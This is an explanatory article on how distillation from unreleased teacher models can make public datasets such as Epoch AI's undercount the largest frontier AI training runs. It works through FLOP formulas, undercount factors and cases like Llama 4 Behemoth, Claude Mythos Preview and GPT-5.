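# Hidden teacher models and the undercounting of frontier AI training compute

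## Training compute, teachers and students

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a widely used public dataset on the subject. Its guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, defines training compute as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system.

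People track training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is also convenient to work with, as Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind explain in a joint 2025 article, because developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and figures from different companies are comparable. The EU AI Act and President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI both singled out models above a compute threshold, and forecasters extend the historical trend to guess what future models will cost and be able to do.

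Public figures on training compute can miss a company's largest run. A company can train a very large model, use it to teach smaller ones, and sell only the smaller ones. If it never describes the large model, a public dataset will list only the small ones. The size of the error depends on what one is counting.

### Counting operations

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training it on one token has two stages. In the forward pass the network turns its input into a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass the computer works out how to adjust the network. For each layer this means calculating how the error changes with the layer's parameters and how it changes with the layer's input, and each calculation costs about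 as much as the forward pass did. So the forward pass costs two operations per parameter and the backward pass four:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The larger version of the original Transformer, the 2017 Google design from which today's language models descend, had 213 million parameters. Google trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, so the formula gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the dataset's documentation that covers these methods, adds up the model's compute layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, which the model looks up rather than multiplies. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

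Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network, so the formula should use the active parameters, not the total. The formula also underestimates compute for small models that read long inputs, because the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, adds operations that the parameter count does not reflect. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) corrects for this with extra terms that shrink as the model grows, so the factor of six is a fair approximation for very large models.

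### Counting chip time

When the parameters or the tokens are unknown, one can start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

In 2020 OpenAI reported that it had trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an image generator, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The chip's peak speed, as given on its data sheet, is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 30%, meaning that 30% of the peak speed goes into useful training operations, and gets 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

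Chips fall short of their peak performance because they wait for data from memory and for other chips across the network, and because work does not divide evenly among them. Epoch puts utilisation in large distributed runs at 30–50%. Examples in its older guide range from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to a reported 62% for one Google system, so the guess at utilisation can alone change a compute estimate by a factor of two.

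The number format can also distort an estimate of training compute. Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports a speed of 390 trillion FLOP per second per chip on 32,000 chips, using 8-bit arithmetic. If those were Nvidia H100s, that is about 39% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only about 20% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation typical of 16-bit training would therefore give about twice the true figure.

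Epoch counts operations where it can, because the hardware method needs this assumption. If a developer has never described a model, outsiders know neither its parameter count nor how many tokens it was trained on, so the hardware method is often the only one available.

### Pre-training, post-training and distillation

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then refines the model, for instance with examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward signal reinforces the behavior that succeeded. The final training run consists of the pre-training and post-training that produce one finished model.

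Pre-training used to account for so much of training compute that the rest could be ignored. Epoch AI and its co-writers estimated that its share was 90–99% when the EU drafted its AI Act. They estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems at length before it answers, used less than a tenth as much compute as its pre-training. They also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, reasoning training would soon use more compute than pre-training. Counting only pre-training tokens therefore gives an increasingly incomplete measure of a training run.

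Distillation changes the source of the lesson. In ordinary pre-training the target at each position is the single token that came next in the text. In distillation a second model, the teacher, reads the same text and supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the student trains to match the whole list. Suppose a sentence runs "she poured the coffee into the" and the text continues with "cup". The teacher might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 25% and "pot" 5%, from which the student learns something about mugs and pots as well. Formally the student minimises

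−Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. There is also a looser usage, in which the student simply trains on text that the teacher has written. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) defines the word that way, as training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. For counting purposes the two are alike: the student's abilities rest partly on compute that went into another model.

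A company may keep the teacher to itself because large models are slow and expensive to run. Every token a model writes takes at least one forward pass, so ten times the active parameters means roughly ten times the operations. Over a model's lifetime, running it usually costs more than pre-training it, according to Busbridge and colleagues. OpenAI faced these costs with GPT‑4.5, its largest chat model when it was released in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and left open whether the company would go on offering it to developers. In April, according to a thread on its developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer interface on 14 July and recommended the cheaper GPT‑4.1. A company that foresaw the same costs and never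 released its model would have left no public trace of it.

### The compute behind a distilled model

Three pieces of work stand behind a distilled model: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and training the student. Busbridge and colleagues write the total as a sum of these, and with the two-operations-per-parameter shortcut it becomes

total ≈ 6 × N(T) × D(T) + 2 × N(T) × D(S) + 6 × N(S) × D(S)

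N(T) and N(S) are the active parameter counts of the teacher and student, D(T) is the number of tokens that trained the teacher, and D(S) is the number that trained the student. The middle term has a coefficient of 2 instead of 6 because the teacher makes only forward passes while it teaches.

A hypothetical company trains a teacher with one trillion active parameters on ten trillion tokens, then distils it into a student with 100 billion active parameters, also on ten trillion tokens.

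| Part | Calculation | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 70% |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
| Training the student | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| Total | | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

The student's own training run accounts for 7% of the total training compute. If the company releases the student and publishes its size and token count, an outsider can correctly calculate that the run used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would have no evidence of the other 93%.

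The gap in training compute between teacher and student can be as large in real cases. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT, its teacher, and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities, according to Epoch AI and its collaborators.

The compute used to run the teacher varies most. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the teacher, has 288 billion active parameters, while its student Maverick has 17 billion. One forward pass through Behemoth takes over five times as many operations as a full training step for Maverick on the same token. Meta avoided most of this extra compute by distilling during Behemoth's own pre-training, where the forward passes it already needed also produced the student's targets. It ran separate passes only for new data added to the student's training. When the teacher generates text, the compute depends on how much text the student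 needs. In the extreme case of Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data, partly with OpenAI's GPT‑4o, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

Whether to count the teacher's costs in the total is an accounting choice. Busbridge and colleagues let each of the two teacher terms be included or left out, and they leave out both when the teacher already exists and its outputs are stored. That is right for an engineer deciding what to do next, because the money is already spent, but wrong for estimating how large a model a company has managed to train.

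### Three quantities and the undercount factor

Much confusion about hidden compute comes from mixing up three different totals.

A company's largest single run is the most compute it has put into training any one model, released or not. For the invented company, this is the teacher's 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The compute behind a released model is the sum of the compute for everything the model depends on, including its teacher. For the hypothetical student, the total is 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When several students share a teacher, each student's total includes all of the teacher's compute, so adding the totals counts that compute several times. Shared teachers are common, since distillation rarely justifies training a teacher that has only one use. Epoch's figure for a model sums pre-training and post-training compute and excludes the teacher's training and work such as generating synthetic data.

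Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models. Epoch AI includes both experiments and final training runs in this total. Suppose the invented company also used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on tests, failed runs and abandoned designs. Its research compute would then be about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times its largest run. Such proportions are plausible. An Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024 separates the run that produced each released model from the "derisking runs" that prepared for it. Epoch AI found that final runs took only a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Thousands of modest experiments could account for the rest just as well as a large hidden model could. Spending also does not convert into FLOP at a single rate, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

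The undercount at issue concerns the largest single run. One can express it as a ratio, the undercount factor:

undercount factor = largest run actually made by a date ÷ largest run recorded by that date

If the invented company were the only one in the world, the factor would be 6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6 × 10²⁴ = 10. It would not be 14, the ratio of the student's total compute to that of its own training run, because running the teacher adds to the total without making any training run larger. For the same reason, using more compute on experiments doesn't change the factor.

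The factor for the field as a whole also depends on other companies' runs. Suppose a competitor has published a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hidden teacher is still the largest run in the world, but the factor for the field falls to 1.2. If the competitor's run was 10²⁶ FLOP, the factor is exactly 1, because the largest run on the public list is also the largest in the world, even though the first company's record still understates its largest run by a factor of ten. A hidden teacher makes the recorded frontier too low only when it is larger than every recorded run, and the factor is then the ratio of its compute to that of the largest recorded run. If the recorded figures were exact, the factor could not fall below 1, since every recorded run is also an actual run. But those figures are estimates, and if the highest one is too high, the factor can come out below 1.

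## What the public datasets count and what they miss

Calculating an undercount factor requires the compute of the largest recorded training run, which usually comes from Epoch AI's models dataset. The Stanford AI Index and the UK government both cite Epoch AI's research. The dataset covered 3,731 models in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to its fields. Others also keep lists, including a Stanford group that maps foundation models and the writer Alan Thompson, who tracks language models. Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements* thanks both for models it found through them, so their lists serve more as sources for the dataset than as independent checks on it.

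### What gets a model into the dataset

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for entry. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must have a component that learns, and someone must have trained it.

Epoch AI's dataset has a category, "Unreleased", for models that the public has no way to use. Epoch AI entered Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while Meta was still training it, because the parameter count and the amount of data were enough to do the calculation. The documentation can also come from someone other than the developer. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine of the early 1950s, has no paper of its own, but Epoch AI includes it because other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch AI might therefore add a secret teacher based on a well-sourced news report, but it has nothing to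 document if the company has told nobody and nothing has leaked.

Epoch marks 1,128 of its entries, about 30%, as notable, and several of its trend analyses use only those. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, comparable historical significance or a high training cost, and staff can add others at their discretion. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $490 million to train, which would put the threshold at about $4.9 million if that is the record. A teacher that its developer has never described has no paper to cite, no users and no published test results. It would easily meet the cost threshold, but nobody can estimate the cost of a training run without knowing that it took place.

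When a developer makes a model in several sizes, Epoch prefers to include the version that used the most compute. This favors including the teacher if it is public, since a teacher is normally the largest model in its family. If the teacher is secret, Epoch would include the largest student instead, which would then appear to be the largest model in the family.

To find new models, Epoch AI runs an automated web search every week and adds models that its staff come across. It expects to add major models within two weeks of release. For its list of models trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4, staff also reviewed recent releases from developers known to own enough chips, looked for high scores on public benchmarks and leaderboards, and went through the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These methods work well for released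 or announced models, but an internal teacher has no leaderboard score or downloads.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) says that its data leave out models that have never been publicly revealed. It also says that the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known, whereas smaller ones may not be. That was a fair assumption for most of the dataset's history, because a company that had paid for a record-breaking model usually wanted to publish or sell it. Distillation weakens the assumption, because the model that a company keeps to itself is then the larger one. The dataset can't be used to test the assumption, because any counterexample would be missing from it.

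### What the compute figure includes

Epoch AI's figure for training compute covers pre-training and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. If a developer builds on an existing model, the figure includes the compute used to train that model too. It excludes the generation of synthetic data, which the EU AI Act counts. The joint article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers also discusses reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and can take a lot of compute to train and run. Epoch's figure presumably excludes that compute as well.

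A model's compute figure therefore includes the compute of its base model but not that of a teacher. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and InstructGPT at 3.2 × 10²³, so nearly all of InstructGPT's figure comes from its base model. Epoch lists DistilBERT, an early distilled model, at 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the 2.8 × 10²⁰ for BERT-Large. DistilBERT's actual teacher was a smaller version of BERT, but if DistilBERT's figure included its teacher's compute, it would still have to be larger than the teacher's.

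If the invented company from the previous section fine-tuned its teacher, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and sold the result, Epoch would record at least 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, provided it could estimate the teacher's training compute. If the company sold the distilled student instead, Epoch would record 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth as much, even though the company's largest training run would be the same.

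There is a reasonable case for treating base models and teachers differently. A fine-tuned model contains the base model's parameters, slightly adjusted, so the earlier training helped produce them. A student usually has a different, smaller set of parameters and takes only outputs from its teacher. Adding the teacher's compute to every student would also bring back the problem of double counting, and it is hard to know where to stop, since language models wrote a good deal of what is now ordinary web text. Datasets could still record that a teacher existed without adding its compute to the student's total. Epoch AI has a field for the base model, filled in for 709 models, but no field for a teacher.

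Generated data has affected estimates of compute growth before. DeepMind announced two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI explained that most of their training compute went on simulating games to produce data. It estimated that the training compute of frontier models grew 3.3× a year after 2018 with the two programs included, and 4.2× a year with them excluded as outliers. Epoch AI appears to have lowered its figures for both programs a great deal since then. Its current table lists them at 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, no more than about a tenth of the figure for a 2016 Google translation system, so they would no longer stand out.

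### How Epoch arrives at a figure

Of the 3,731 models, 1,429 (38%) have a compute figure. Coverage is better among notable models. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models for 2023, and 44 of them (63%) had a compute estimate.

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it counts operations if it can and works from chip time if it cannot. If neither method works, it may infer compute from how well the model scores on benchmarks, an approach that a later section examines. This last method needs scores, so it cannot reach a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP from Epoch AI has examples of each kind of evidence:

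| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameter count and dataset size |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, available hardware and company statements |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with earlier Claude models and with rivals |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | Probably above 10²⁵, given its likely base model and Google's resources |

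Eight of the 33 models on the list, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no training compute figure. All eight come from OpenAI or Google. Epoch is fairly sure that each one passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because of how well it performs and how many chips its developer has, but cannot say by how much. The missing figures are therefore concentrated at two of the companies with the most compute, which are also among those most able to train a large teacher. Epoch noted in its 2025 projections that frontier developers in general have been publishing fewer training details.

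Epoch AI gives each of its compute estimates a confidence status, which stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate can usually be rated "Confident" even when the utilisation rate is unknown, because the plausible range of rates is narrow. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated "Likely" because its developers did not report what number format they used on their single chip, which could change the result fourfold. The GPT-4 estimate is rated "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the duration of the run. Taken literally, a factor of 31 around the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range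 is higher than the estimate for any other model on the list.

Epoch AI's confidence status applies to the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size). Epoch has assigned a status to 3,535 models, well over twice as many as have a compute figure, so a "Confident" record may contain no compute estimate. The intervals reflect uncertainty only about runs that Epoch knows of, so a student's compute can have a tight and correct interval while its teacher has no entry.

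### The recorded trend

Epoch AI's best-known result, which comes from these figures, is that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4× to 6× a year (*Trends in AI*, last updated November 2026).

Epoch AI's site defines "frontier" in two ways. The overview of its dataset, *Data on AI Models* (2025), defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. The field guide and the trends page use the top 5, so the current 5× figure describes the five largest language models at any time. Epoch AI's analysis of how long training runs last also uses the top 5, while the 2024 study used the top 10. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, staff clarified the criterion in May 2025, but the entry doesn't give the old or new wording.

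The choice of cut-off makes little difference in the recorded data. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the single largest model to the top 20 and found similar growth rates. It estimated growth for language models after mid-2020 at 5.0× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. Two more years of data have narrowed that interval but left the central estimate unchanged. The section on the slope covers how a hidden run would affect a trend based on five models rather than ten.

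A 2026 summary by Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an outside estimate. Epoch AI put Grok 4 at 246 million H100-hours by starting from what was known about Grok-3 and making assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Together, the two figures imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, a little above the 30–50% that Epoch considers typical, or at about 29% of their 8-bit peak. The FLOP estimate for Grok 4 is only about 9% higher than the one for Grok-3, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either, so the ranking of the two may well be wrong.

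The biggest runs alone give a growth rate consistent with the headline rate. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, released just over five years later, used about 1,600 times as much. That is growth of roughly 4.2× a year, towards the bottom of Epoch's interval.

Public data on training compute is sparse after Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) notes in a footnote that Epoch has limited data for closed frontier models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) beyond early 2025. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP shows the same gap. In late 2026 its newest entries still dated from around the middle of 2025. It had no models from 2026, open or closed, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by then, and it did not include Grok 4. None of Epoch's main pages on the subject gives a compute figure for a closed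 model released in 2026.

The trends page gives a further hint of this. It puts total growth among the top-5 models since 2020 at a factor of about 10,000, which takes 5.7 years at 5× a year. Growth that began in January 2020 would reach that factor in autumn 2025, so the page, updated in November 2026, may still describe data that stop about a year earlier. But the factor is a round number, and Epoch does not give the start and end dates behind it.

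If the frontier had kept growing at 5× a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, someone would have made a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Epoch AI records nothing close to that. Companies may have made such runs without describing them, or they may have slowed down, and the recorded frontier would stay flat in either case. There is a precedent for a slowdown. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was under pressure to release quickly and had not yet worked out how to use much more post-training compute productively. That comparison covers only each model's final training run, and Epoch thought that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

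### How a teacher drops out

A teacher can go missing from the dataset, or from the trend, in four ways, and they do not all affect the undercount factor.

In the simplest case, nobody outside the company knows the teacher model exists, so the dataset has no entry for it. Any upper limit on the undercount factor then has to come from other evidence, such as the number of chips the company had.

Sometimes the public knows about a model but not how much compute its training took. The model may have an entry with an empty compute field, as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do. Since Epoch ranks frontier models by compute, a model without a figure cannot count among the top 5, and the trend is calculated as if it didn't exist. This can affect the recorded frontier as much as a model the public doesn't know about, but researchers know where to look and can often estimate a minimum. For o3, Epoch reasons that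 OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which suggests more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A teacher may also enter the dataset late. Epoch AI adds prominent models within days or weeks of disclosure, but a company can wait much longer to disclose a model. Epoch AI dates each entry by the model's publication, announcement or release, not by when training finished. Suppose a company completes a run three times larger than any on record and reveals it a year later. If the recorded frontier has grown 5× at a steady rate in the meantime, the teacher was larger than every recorded run for about eight months, but it enters the dataset below the frontier and may not make the top five. Because the entry carries the later date, the chart of past frontiers still leaves the teacher out of those eight months.

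Finally, Epoch may record the teacher properly but not link it to its student. Behemoth has an entry, but no field in Maverick's record identifies Behemoth as its teacher. This does not affect the undercount factor, since the largest run is recorded, but it misleads anyone who looks up the student to see how much compute its abilities depend on. Information about teachers appears only where someone has put it in a note. In the list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the explanation for one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, addresses the question. Epoch AI cites a statement by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model. For GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and most of the others, a reader of the list cannot tell whether there was a teacher.

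## Known cases of teachers and unreleased models

Several companies have disclosed large models that they kept from the public, and several smaller models are known to have been trained with a larger teacher. These cases show which gaps in the record occur in practice and how large they are. Among the developers discussed here, only Meta has said that it used a withheld model, Llama 4 Behemoth, to teach models that the public can use.

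### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. It credited their quality to distillation from Behemoth, a larger model that was still in training and not yet released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts later reports that Meta had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favor of a closed model.

Meta published Behemoth's active parameter count and described a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. Token counts for the two students appear in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the tokens gives the compute of each run:

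| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Behemoth's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 13 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 23 |

The students have the same number of active parameters, so the two multiples differ only because Scout was trained on more text. The result for Behemoth matches Epoch AI's preliminary figure. The result may be too low, because 30 trillion tokens is a minimum and Scout was trained on about 40 trillion. Training Behemoth on 40 trillion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

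At the speed Meta reported for its 32,000 chips, the whole cluster would need about 48 days to perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a plausible length for a run of this size, which supports the order of magnitude.

Behemoth causes no undercount because Epoch lists it with a compute figure. Even if Meta had kept it secret, the estimate of the field's largest run would not have changed. Epoch lists Grok-3, which xAI released two months earlier, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times Behemoth's compute. Meta's largest listed run would have been Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an undercount by a factor of about 1.4.

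Secrecy about the teacher would have distorted Meta's apparent progress much more. Recorded training compute would have fallen seventeenfold, from 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model to 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, while Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks. An outsider would probably have attributed the whole improvement to better training methods. Those methods explain some of it, but Meta attributes a substantial part to the teacher.

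### Models that companies withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against general release, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead offered the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Big Technology's newsletter article *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that roughly 50 partners had access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. It also raised the possibility that Anthropic was using talk of danger to hide a shortage of chips for serving the model to everyone. If so, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for the same reason that a company might keep an expensive teacher model to itself.

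There is little public evidence on Mythos Preview's compute. A blog post about the model, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, found no reliable estimates for recent models. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP. He based this on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, so the figure depends on how much of it he thought went into one run.

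If Greenblatt is right, Mythos Preview used about twice as much compute as Grok 4, which Epoch AI still named as the largest known run in September 2026. The undercount factor would then be at least 2 for the whole field and nearly 7 for Anthropic alone, since its largest run with a compute figure in Epoch's list is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Greenblatt's number may be too high. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the news site Transformer. The two views do not necessarily conflict, because this forecast covers only pre-training and Greenblatt's total may include a good deal of post-training.

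Mythos Preview therefore belongs with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are publicly known models whose training compute is not known outside the companies that built them. Unlike them, it may have been the largest training run in the world when Anthropic announced it. Forecasting AI Futures notes that 10²⁷ FLOP roughly matches the long-run trend for the period. On that reading, actual training compute kept growing after Grok 4 while the highest recorded figure did not.

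It is unknown whether Mythos Preview taught any other Claude model. Anthropic said its findings from testing the model would inform the release of later Claude models and their safeguards, but that statement did not cover training data. The company later released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as a modest improvement on cybersecurity benchmarks.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model that outsiders knew only by its code name, Spud. Big Technology called it "massive", but Brockman's quoted remarks contain no parameter count or compute figure. Code names are hard to use for counting models because a company can build several products on one base model without naming any of them after it.

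In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. In October OpenAI published several hundred mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Neither model is known to have taught another. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025, so neither would appear on it regardless of training compute.

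The training compute of either model is hard to estimate from public information. The name GPT-6.1 Astra suggests an update to GPT-6 Astra, so the two may share a pre-training run, and the shelved model may add little to the record. But OpenAI's version numbers are a poor guide to training compute, as GPT-5 shows. The mathematics manuscripts are evidence of ability, but a model can also get better results by working longer on each problem or making many attempts, which uses inference compute rather than training compute.

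### Teachers from outside the company

A student's teacher can also be a public model or another company's model. The student's training compute figure then leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but the student's developer has no larger training run of its own to hide.

Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI's usual method would leave out the compute used to generate this text, which came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Including it would make the estimate 1.25 times as large if that quarter comes on top of pre-training, or 1.33 times as large if it is part of a combined budget. Both corrections are well within the factor of 3 that Epoch allows for its most confident estimates.

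Adding GPT-4o's own training would change phi-4's total far more, since Epoch lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But that run already has an entry under OpenAI, and counting it again under Microsoft would suggest that Microsoft had trained a model of that size for phi-4.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training models on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly gathered its data in at least 10 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these came to about 100 billion tokens, based on researcher Nathan Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

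Producing those tokens would have taken little compute compared with a frontier training run. If the Claude model had one trillion active parameters, an illustrative figure, writing 100 billion tokens would take 2 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a tenth of a percent of Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4. This computation ran on Anthropic's chips, so an estimate based on MiniMax's hardware would not include it.

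Distillation from a public model can take even less compute. DeepSeek trained several students from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI calculates that this took about 4 billion tokens from R1, in 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so one forward pass per token comes to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch estimates for training R1. The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%.

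For such a student, Epoch's rules count the compute used to train its Qwen base but none of the compute used to train R1. A newcomer could therefore perform surprisingly well for its listed compute, but that wouldn't show who trained its teacher. The teacher might be a secret model at the same company, but R1 is public, and MiniMax's teacher would be a rival's product.

The accusations against MiniMax and the others give developers another reason for secrecy. If rivals can narrow the gap by training on a model's outputs, a developer may prefer to restrict access to its best model. Epoch mentions such restrictions as one limit on how far companies with less compute can catch up through distillation. The developer could still train its own smaller models on the restricted one.

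### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Every earlier GPT model took more training compute than the one before it, and OpenAI historically used around 100 times more with each whole-number generation. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop without a hidden teacher, although a hidden teacher would also produce a smaller flagship that outperforms its predecessor.

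Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, and these methods made extra post-training compute much more useful. Epoch judges that tripling post-training compute became at least as valuable as tripling pre-training compute.

Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million and, in Epoch's judgement, help at least as much. A developer with a limited budget would triple post-training.

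Epoch estimates that reasoning techniques also cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustrative example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that uses these techniques matches an earlier model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth. Epoch describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

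This shows that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why the company didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself, which would presumably have produced an even better model. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which take longer and use more compute on a larger model because the model has to attempt each problem before it can learn from the result. It also requires high-quality training problems, which people have to design and collect.

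OpenAI was short of time. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. According to Transformer, You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

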